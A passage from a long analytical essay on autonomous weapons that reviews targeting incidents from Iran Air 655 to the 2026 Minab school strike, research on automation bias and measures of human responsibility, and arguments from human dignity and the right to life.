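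The evidence is unusually good because Aegis recorded its own data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, found that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian identification code, while crew members reported it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The investigators cited stress and "scenario fulfillment", one of the human failings that Arkin expects machines to avoid. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

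The case supports Arkin, since people made the error despite correct sensor data. But it doesn't show that a fully automatic Aegis would not have shot down the airliner, because it would have applied firing criteria that the same officers had set.

In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew after the batteries' computers misidentified the planes. None of the dead were civilians, but a system that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile could also mistake an airliner for one. On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. A British board of inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified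 the Tornado if the crew had waited.

On 2 April another battery's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, reconstructs the incident in *Army of None* (2018). An officer told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, without deciding to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired seconds later, and the missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

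### Drones without a pilot

In 2021, the UN's panel of experts on Libya reported that in March 2020 drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link. Journalists have often cited the report to call the Kargu-2 the first autonomous weapon to kill a person, but the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or give evidence that one had attacked in its autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to choose the target. The case shows little more than that such a weapon was probably on the battlefield.

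The Russian drone that missed the propane tanks it was targeting and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is much better documented. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, an operator programs this type of drone to fly to a location, such as a filling station, where the drone selects its final target. Investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. The onboard computer held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case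 of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side of the war, from Ukrainian officials and experts. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers inside two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. If the account is right, the weapon was autonomous and no supervisor could have intervened. But the software had little freedom, because a person had already sent an explosive drone to a filling station in a city. That choice put civilians at risk before the computer recognised anything.

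Human control of each strike also fails to protect civilians when the operator wants to kill them. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians in and around Kherson, in attacks it found to be deliberate. The operators watched live video and steered the drones themselves.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender was a decision-support system and did not fire weapons itself. But the officers said that early in the war they had treated its output almost as an order, often spending about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.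 At that speed, one officer working eight-hour days could review the whole list in 26 days. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the markings were wrong. At that rate, the full list would contain about 3,700 mistakes, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that humans approved the strikes but disagree about what the approval involved, and outsiders cannot settle this without the military's records.

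Later reporting from Gaza describes an error that a supervisor caught. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in February 2025 that an AI-assisted system had attached a spreadsheet called "finals" to several people's profiles as evidence against them. The officer opened it and found an exam list naming at least 1,000 school pupils. Catching the error required an officer who could read the document and had time to do so.

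In other strikes the software may have worked as intended. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israeli officers had used an AI audio tool to estimate where the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was calling from, and bombed the area on 31 October 2023. The strike killed Biari and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians. A better classifier would not have saved the civilians, because they died near the intended target.

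The worst documented case of 2026 occurred on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) gives a toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), while Iranian state media reported 182.

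The error was years old. Torpey, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, writes that US databases listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Yet by 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for merging intelligence and planning strikes, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

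People were supposed to catch such problems, but the Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes.

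Officials disagree about how much the software is to blame. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said some users had relied on Maven too heavily and, for unclear reasons, expected it to flag stale records. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the view in its title to unnamed sources, and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Accounts also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, the language model involved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) wrote that it does not create targets directly but helps Maven identify points of interest.

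According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that people had ignored the warnings for "expediency". If so, this was worse than over-reliance, because the software flagged the problem and its human supervisors let the strike go ahead anyway. The sources' account is compatible with Bloomberg's if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, but only the Pentagon's own inquiry could confirm that, and it was still unpublished in late October.

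Since the strike, Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks could well work better than a tired officer, but they would not have helped in Minab if people had dismissed their warnings as they reportedly dismissed the earlier ones.

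### Nominal and effective supervision

Supervision is only nominal unless the person with the authority to stop a strike would in fact stop a wrong one. To do that, the supervisor needs enough time, information that does not simply repeat the machine's, a willingness to refuse, and superiors who accept a refusal. At least one of these was missing in each of these cases.

| Case | What could have revealed the mistake | Why it did not stop the strike |
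|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The airliner was climbing | Crew members reported a descent |
| RAF Tornado | A change in its flight path | The crew fired first |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | The intelligence on each person | Officers spent about 20 seconds on a name |
| Minab | The analyst's note, recent images, the school's website | Planners never saw the note and apparently checked nothing else |
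| Zaporizhzhia | A view of the building in the way | The drone had no link to an operator |

Minab is the most troubling case in the table for a rule on human control. The site did not move, and the evidence had been available for years. By every account humans approved the strike, so requiring human approval would have changed nothing. A requirement to look at a recent image of each building probably would have saved the school, though it would also have slowed a campaign whose planners wanted speed.

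A nominal supervisor can also take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. Devitt (2022) calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Devitt argues that poorly informed operators cannot be morally blameworthy unless they caused their own ignorance.

### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike investigators, experimenters can control whether people get good advice, bad advice or none. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

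Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in military decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants made a first judgment, some received a suggestion that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI. They could then keep their answer or change it.

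People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make a wary operator too trusting. These results may not apply to soldiers, however, because the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, while soldiers work under orders and may die if they hesitate.

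*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments with a total of 558 people. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. When the robot disagreed with them, most people reversed their judgment (about two-thirds in the larger experiment). Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

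Experts are less likely to follow a machine's mistakes, but they still do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on the critical use of AI diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's help. Those shown advice with deliberate errors in half their cases scored 73% overall, compared with 85% for the rest.

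These studies show that people who can spot an error on their own often miss it once a machine has given them an answer, though none measures how often an officer would approve a strike on a school. The experiments may overestimate how well human supervisors catch errors in the field, because Holbrook's robot was wrong half the time, and an operator whose system has been right for weeks has better reason to stop checking.

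### Measuring the human's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate how much a human operator adds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. They define the human's share of causal responsibility as

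Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the outcome that the human and machine produce together, such as striking or not striking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before any of the Y values are known. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once all of them are known, which in the model can come only from the human. A ratio of 1 means the outcome does not depend on the machine, and 0 means the machine determines it completely. When the machine only labels each object and a person then decides, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the label.

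On the road with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, the recognition system flags 29 vehicles, 19 military and 10 civilian. Suppose that an operator must approve each strike, approves all 29 and orders no others. Before anyone knows the system's labels, the uncertainty about whether a given vehicle will be struck is about 0.19 bits. Once the labels are known, no uncertainty is left, so the operator's share is 0 / 0.19 = 0. The operator could have saved the ten civilian vehicles, but the outcome is the same as if the system had struck every flagged vehicle without asking for approval.

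If the operator refuses one strike, the remaining uncertainty is 0.029 × 0.216, or about 0.006 bits. The total is now 0.184 bits, so the operator's share is about 3%. The table compares this share with those of operators who refuse more strikes.

| What the operator does | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 29 strikes | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses one, a civilian vehicle | 19 | 9 | 0.03 |
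| Refuses nine, all civilian | 19 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Refuses nine at random | about 13 | about 7 | 0.18 |

In the last two rows, an excellent supervisor and one who refuses strikes at random get the same score, because the ratio measures influence and not judgment. A low score is also ambiguous, because a careful operator who checks every vehicle and finds that the machine was right each time scores 0, even though that operator would have stopped a wrong strike. The ratio can identify a supervisor who changes nothing, but showing whether changes would have helped requires a count of wrong strikes.

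Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets for a human who can overrule it. They measure how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets by the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in standard deviations. When the machine's ability is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times the human's, the share is close to zero. If the human and the machine are equally good, the share is between 40% and 80%, and is higher when both are poor. These figures assume that operators are perfectly rational, know how good the machine is and have their own source of information. The reviewers of the Minab target apparently had no such source, because they were relying on the same stale records.

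Douer and Meyer's model assigns the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each strike and to one who can only abort it, as long as both have the same information and act on it in the same way. Diplomats put great weight on the difference between these arrangements. It matters mainly because of time, which the model leaves out. If an operator is distracted for a minute, a strike that needs approval does not happen, but one that the operator can only abort goes ahead.

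*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also tested the model in laboratory experiments, where participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and how much they felt they had. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system much better than they were. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it means a human check can add errors as well as remove them.

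Douer and Meyer conclude that as machines improve, armies will have to either remove the human or limit the automation, because anything in between risks keeping people only to satisfy a regulation. Their model also allows a third option, which is to give the operator information that the machine lacks, such as a live view from another angle or a current list of schools and clinics. The operator's share in the model rises with the quality of that information, so a rule requiring independent information would achieve more than one requiring only a human signature.

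### What nobody has counted

These cases cannot show that either AI or human supervision makes war more dangerous for civilians, because there is no comparison group. Airwars' study of Somalia had the same problem. Planners without Maven might have bombed the same school from the same database, but they would probably have got through fewer targets that day and might have had time to check them.

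The most useful information is secret. The Israeli army has not released its checks of Lavender, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab. An official told CNN, in a report that Egypt Independent carried, that the Minab review took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Successes are even harder to see, because few people hear about it when a supervisor refuses a bad recommendation and nobody dies. The public record therefore overstates how often supervision fails, by an unknown amount.

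Most of the cases also involve people who chose or approved the target. Of the incidents here, only the Zaporizhzhia drone and the Patriot that fired in automatic mode clearly attacked without a human decision to do so. The record is therefore weak evidence of how often autonomous weapons hit civilians, but better evidence of how well the usual remedy, human approval of each strike, works. That remedy failed in Minab and, if the officers' account is right, routinely in Gaza.

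Armies could directly measure how well human supervisors catch civilian targets without revealing anything about their operations. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray queue to see whether screeners notice them. A military could plant known civilian sites among the targets awaiting approval, with a block that prevents a real strike, and publish the share that its officers reject. If officers approve 18 of 20 planted sites, their supervision is nominal, whatever the regulations require.

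## The argument from human dignity

Suppose the munition over the road struck only enemy armoured vehicles, never hit a bus or an ambulance, and held fire when a crew surrendered. Many opponents would still want states to prohibit it. They think a machine should not determine that a person dies, even an enemy soldier whom the laws of war allow the other side to kill. They usually make this argument in terms of human dignity, but they disagree about what the machine takes away: a human judgment about the life at stake, respect for the enemy as a person, or soldiers' freedom to hold their fire. An objection can defeat one version of the argument without defeating the others.

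### A death that nobody weighed

Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), argues that machines should not hold the power of life and death, even if they come to aim better than people. He relies on the philosopher Peter Asaro's premise that people may use lethal force only after deliberating about it. Asaro adds that nobody can delegate a power they do not have, so an officer who has no authority to kill without deliberating cannot authorise a machine to do so. Heyns concludes that killings by autonomous weapons are arbitrary and so violate the right to life.

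Heyns argues that the officer who launched the munition considered the road, the time limit and the target profile too early and in terms that were too general. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which legislators may have debated for months but which leaves no judge to consider whether a particular prisoner should die. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court relied partly on the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because parliament had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people could be killed.

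These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the laws of war generally let soldiers attack enemy soldiers for their status, without asking whether each one deserves it. A prisoner in custody threatens nobody, and the airline passengers have done nothing. A gunner who shells a trench does not judge each man in it. If people may already kill others for belonging to a category, Heyns needs to explain why it is not enough for an officer to deliberate about the category. His best answer is that an attack in war has had to be lawful and a human being has also had to find it warranted in the case at hand, and that an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement.

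Heyns also argues from Kant's premise that nobody may treat a person as a mere thing. In his view, someone attacked by an autonomous weapon becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), go further and write that giving a programmed machine the ability to decide to kill "is to abandon the concept of human dignity". Heyns admits that few people under attack in a modern war have any real chance to plead for their lives, but he thinks the bare possibility still matters. He gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who in December 1943 escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down.

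But a cruise missile does not weigh lives either, and nobody can plead with an artillery shell. Heyns's defenders can reply that the person who fires a missile at a barracks has chosen that barracks, so the missile only carries out a decision, while nobody has chosen the particular vehicle that an autonomous munition will hit. This reply works for aimed fire but not for artillery that shells a crossroads all night to keep the enemy from using it, since the gunners do not know whom they will kill. Someone who accepts the shelling has to explain why an autonomous munition that would strike only tanks at the same crossroads is worse. One could consistently condemn both, but then the objection is to killing unknown people at a distance, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

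Soldiers also kill without reflection, as when a frightened sentry fires at a shape in the dark. This does not refute Heyns, because people can be bound by a standard that they often break. A judge who passes sentence without reading the file does wrong, but that is no reason for courts to decide sentences by lot. Still, less is at stake when people barely deliberate. If officers spend 20 seconds on a name, as they reportedly did with Lavender, an army that replaced them with a machine would lose very little deliberation.

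Heyns's position is less strict than his rhetoric about "death by algorithm" suggests. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force. He allows that programming the machine could be enough, provided that a human has a real chance to override it. He thinks meaningful human control could exist, for example, when a weapon enters a building to kill one military commander whom a human has identified, sparing the civilians who would die if an air force flattened the building. He would still consider a general ban if the risk of abuse were high.

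### Respect for the enemy

Robert Sparrow's version of the argument is about how killers regard the people they kill. Heyns borrows the underlying idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that force on the battlefield must remain part of a relationship between persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy can still see him as a human being. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to convey this respect for enemy combatants or, worse, convey contempt. He concludes that they are evil in themselves, but concedes that the theoretical basis for this conclusion is weaker than some critics claim.

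A 2016 reply to *Robots and respect* argues that the line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, because a bomber crew flying above cloud has hardly more of a relationship with the people below than an officer who launches an autonomous munition over a road. It also argues, against Sparrow, that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but would kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, an ordinary understanding of respect would allow it to send the weapons.

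Paul Scharre finds the complaint "almost bizarre", because soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. They burn them, bury them under rubble and leave them to bleed. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* answers that Scharre has missed the point. The objection is that moral agents owe one another respect and a machine is not a moral agent, whether or not death by robot is more horrible. This is a fair reply, but it creates a difficulty. If only moral agents can show or withhold respect, the munition cannot wrong anyone, and the question is whether the officer who launched it did. The same question arises about the night shelling of the crossroads, where the gunners are just as ignorant of their victims.

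Some philosophers define respect in a way that a machine can satisfy. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a basic standard for acts in a just war: the attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from others, not target non-combatants, and minimise incidental harm to them. The paper therefore treats a weapon as respectful if it acts as a responsible combatant would. On this definition, the flawless munition automatically counts as respectful, and dignity adds almost nothing to the question of competence. Sparrow would reject the definition because it leaves out the attitude behind the attack.

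### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than people do. Their objection starts from the fact that those laws permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never require them to, so an army may leave an enemy soldier alone for any reason or none.

They illustrate this with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the political philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell saw a fascist soldier running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He could lawfully have shot the soldier but did not, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". A munition programmed to strike whatever matches its profile would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that such weapons would replace the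 selective use of lawful force with its use against every lawful target, all the time.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument requires only that the attacker be able to refuse, whether from pity, principle or whim. It is not mainly about compassion, so it avoids a problem for critics of the weapons, who often praise human feeling and then have to explain away anger and cruelty. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the ability to refuse as part of dignity on both sides, because the attacker remains the author of the act and the person under attack can hope for a different outcome.

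The argument is right that perfect legal compliance would leave something out, but several of its steps are doubtful. The officer can still decline to launch the munition, or can give it a narrower target profile than the law requires, such as only vehicles driving towards the front. Commanders routinely restrict their troops in this way, so an autonomous weapon need not use all the force the law allows. Soldiers are also less free to hold fire than Orwell's story suggests, since armies can punish those who refuse a lawful order to attack.

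An uncertain outcome cannot be enough to preserve dignity either. Suppose programmers made the munition spare one matching vehicle in ten at random. Every crew would then have some hope of surviving, and the army would no longer destroy everything it lawfully could, but few people would think this restored the crews' dignity. The important thing must be that a person chooses. Shany and Shereshevsky seem to agree, because they doubt that a machine built to imitate human restraint would fully answer their concern about agency.

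They also think a formal ability to refuse is enough for that choice, even under heavy pressure or automation bias, because courts hold soldiers responsible for what they do under pressure. They therefore do not extend their objection to decision-support systems. This standard seems too low. The operator who approves all 29 proposed strikes would meet it, and so preserve the dignity of everyone on the road, while contributing nothing to the outcome.

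Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, offers a version that avoids this problem. He thinks the main threat to dignity is speed rather than autonomy itself. When weapons communicate and strike within microseconds, people lose the opportunity to reason about decisions that require value judgments. He wants engineers to design systems in which humans and machines depend on each other and which run slowly enough for a person to think. This would rule out the 20-second approval as well as the unsupervised strike. A munition that circles for two hours and could show an operator each vehicle before diving would meet this standard more easily.

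Shany and Shereshevsky do not treat their argument as absolute. Autonomous weapons might be justified if they could greatly reduce suffering in war, but the state that wanted to use them would bear the burden of justifying their use.

### Heller's case against "the human"

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), co-author of *Beyond the Ban*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume a human soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, never acts out of fear or hatred, and reliably turns thought into action. Decades of psychological research show that no such person exists. Anyone who cites the enemies spared by compassionate soldiers must also consider the civilians whom soldiers have killed on purpose. Heller also argues that sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane than more humane because of unintended consequences, such as the spared enemy returning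 to the fight.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accuse Heller of treating human soldiers as beyond redemption and overrating machines. They write that humanity is "an endless disappointment in war" but suspect we will miss it. They insist it matters that a machine has no conception of the value of life. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds that they never explain how a human decision behind each killing keeps war from becoming barbaric. He says his own position is a prediction that evidence could refute, and that he will join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they never match soldiers in complying with the law.

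The psychological studies Heller cites weaken some versions of the dignity argument more than others. They are a serious problem for the claim that soldiers' compassion makes war gentler overall. They barely affect Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, which depends on soldiers being able to refuse, not on their being wise. Heyns can accept all of the studies and still argue that a biased judgment about a life is better than none.

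Heller's moral challenge is harder to answer. Suppose that soldiers fighting along the road would kill ten civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill five. Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject the weapons in that case. Most victims would rather survive than have a human decide their fate. Heyns replies that the right to life protects a dignified life and not biological existence alone, so saving more lives does not settle the matter. His reply is hard to accept when civilians would die to protect dignity that belongs mostly to soldiers whom the army may lawfully kill. Shany and Shereshevsky's position that dignity counts heavily but can be outweighed by saving many lives is more defensible.

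Dignity and civilian lives may also conflict less often than Heller's question implies. An army with a good decision-support system can get most of the machine's accuracy and keep human judgment. The two conflict only where the human check leads to more civilian deaths, for instance because operators override good recommendations, or because the enemy jams the link and the only alternative is a cruder weapon. Dignity is a good reason to prefer combining machine accuracy with human judgment wherever that works.

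### Whether so vague an idea should come first

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban but doubts that the argument from dignity is enough to justify one. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2019) finds that "dignity" has several meanings and that other weapons and technologies also violate it. She recommends combining several arguments. She lists the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among earlier critics of basing a prohibition on dignity.

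Dignity has no settled historical meaning either. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes a scholar who warns that anyone looking for an unambiguous historical basis will be disappointed. One source of the trouble, according to *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, is that writers sometimes attribute dignity to the moral person, defined by intentions and choices, and sometimes to the visible person whom others can humiliate. Thinkers in the Socratic tradition held that people can lose their dignity only through their own acts. On that view, the army that sent the munition risks losing its dignity, while the crew it kills keeps theirs. Heyns also considers the dignity of those in whose name a machine kills, arguing that they lose the chance to act as moral agents.

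In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer draw the opposite conclusion from Sharkey and want campaigners to put dignity first. They agree that current machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but they see two dangers in making that the main argument. Engineers might one day solve the problem, which would remove the case for a ban. The argument also implies that there is nothing wrong with sending machines to kill combatants, who have dignity too. It could lead states to settle for restricting the weapons to places such as the high seas instead of prohibiting them entirely.

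Defenders of the dignity argument answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and that the laws of war depend on all three. The comparison only partly helps them. Lawyers disagree about hard cases of proportionality, but they agree that an army may not destroy a full hospital to kill one sniper. People disagree about even the central case for dignity, which is whether a machine that lawfully kills an enemy soldier wrongs that soldier.

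Rosert and Sauer give two replies to the objection that the dead are dead whoever killed them. The first, that a machine strips its victims of recognition as human beings, is the claim in dispute. The second is that a society that lets machines kill for it no longer has soldiers who carry the burden of having killed, and may become less aware of what its wars involve. This reply is stronger because it does not depend on what the victim experiences. The prediction could be wrong, but it gives people a reason to care whether a human makes the decision to kill, even if victims do not. The argument also applies to some extent to remote warfare in general.

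Their strategic advice deserves some caution, because an argument that no improvement in technology can refute is convenient for a campaign but not necessarily true. Still, the advice fits the problem. Anyone who objects to the flawless munition needs an argument of this kind, because that weapon is assumed to pose no risk to civilians.

### Crews, empty vehicles and the flawless weapon

None of the three main versions of the dignity argument depends on the weapon making mistakes. They differ over what a human would have to do. The table shows what their premises imply in four cases where every strike is lawful and accurate.

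| Case | Heyns and Asaro | Sparrow | Shany and Shereshevsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun destroys a missile with nobody aboard | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| The munition selects a crewed armoured vehicle | Objection | Objection | Objection |
| An officer names one commander and a weapon finds him in a building minutes later | Probably none | Probably none | Objection if nobody can intervene |
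| An operator approves every proposed strike without thinking | Objection | Unclear | None |

The dignity argument does not apply to strikes that cannot hurt anyone. These include most uses of defence guns at sea, as well as attacks on unoccupied radars and parked vehicles. Heyns says explicitly that he is concerned with force against human beings, not objects.

A crewed vehicle is harder to classify. The munition's target profile describes a hull and an engine, so it technically targets an object, but three or four people die when it hits. Heyns's main premise is that nobody should die without a human having judged the killing necessary, and nobody has judged that about the crew. He also counts incidental casualties among those whom the weapon treats as objects. His reasoning therefore covers the crews of tanks and warships, as well as passers-by. The argument would not apply to the crew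 if the wrong consisted in turning a person's body into sensor data, because the sensor never registered them. States that want to ban only weapons aimed directly at people need another reason for leaving weapons that target crewed vehicles out of the ban.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Campaigners often use the Martens Clause to turn the moral objection into a legal one. The clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, appears in the preambles to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under it, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that if machine killing offends humanity or the public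 conscience, it is already unlawful, or at least that states ought to outlaw it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can achieve. Shany and Shereshevsky think judges and other interpreters could use it to fill a gap, and that the freedom to hold fire is part of the principle of humanity. But they note that key states largely rejected a similar attempt in 2009, when the ICRC relied on humanity and military necessity to argue that soldiers should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. They also warn that governments could cite military necessity in the same way to justify harm that the present rules do not clearly allow. For these reasons they would prefer a new rule written for autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer, who want to keep the moral argument at the centre, worry that relying on such a controversial clause invites another legal dispute.

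The phrase "public conscience" makes opinion polls seem relevant. Rosert and Sauer cite a 2013 survey in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and a 2018 YouGov survey in which 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. They describe the public's reaction as mostly visceral and therefore expect an appeal to dignity to gain support.

Experiments suggest that the public's reaction to autonomous weapons depends a good deal on circumstances. Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on the American public for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

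Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested how accuracy affects attitudes to autonomous weapons in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with weapons under human control, and opposition was weaker among those who expected the machine to make fewer mistakes. The researchers found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

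These results suggest that much of the opposition is about mistakes, so it is risky to cite polls as proof that the public conscience condemns killing by machine as such. The public conscience is also not the same as majority opinion, and Heyns's argument would be no weaker if most people rejected it. Sparrow's argument is more vulnerable to shifts in opinion because it relies partly on conventional attitudes, which he takes to be strongly against these weapons. If people came to see an accurate machine as an acceptable way to fight, sending one would no longer express the contempt he objects to.

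## Human rights in war and policing

The right to life is a legal rule that most states have accepted by treaty, whereas philosophers disagree about what dignity requires. The right applies in peacetime as well as in war, so it covers weapons that police or border guards might use where the laws of war do not apply. Soldiers may kill in circumstances where police may not, so a weapon that is lawful on a battlefield could be unlawful at a border.

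### When a killing is arbitrary

Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Governments may not suspend this right, even in an emergency. It is not absolute, however, because the article prohibits only arbitrary killing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites the view of the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who interpret the covenant, that a killing can be arbitrary because it is unjust or unpredictable, not only because it is illegal.

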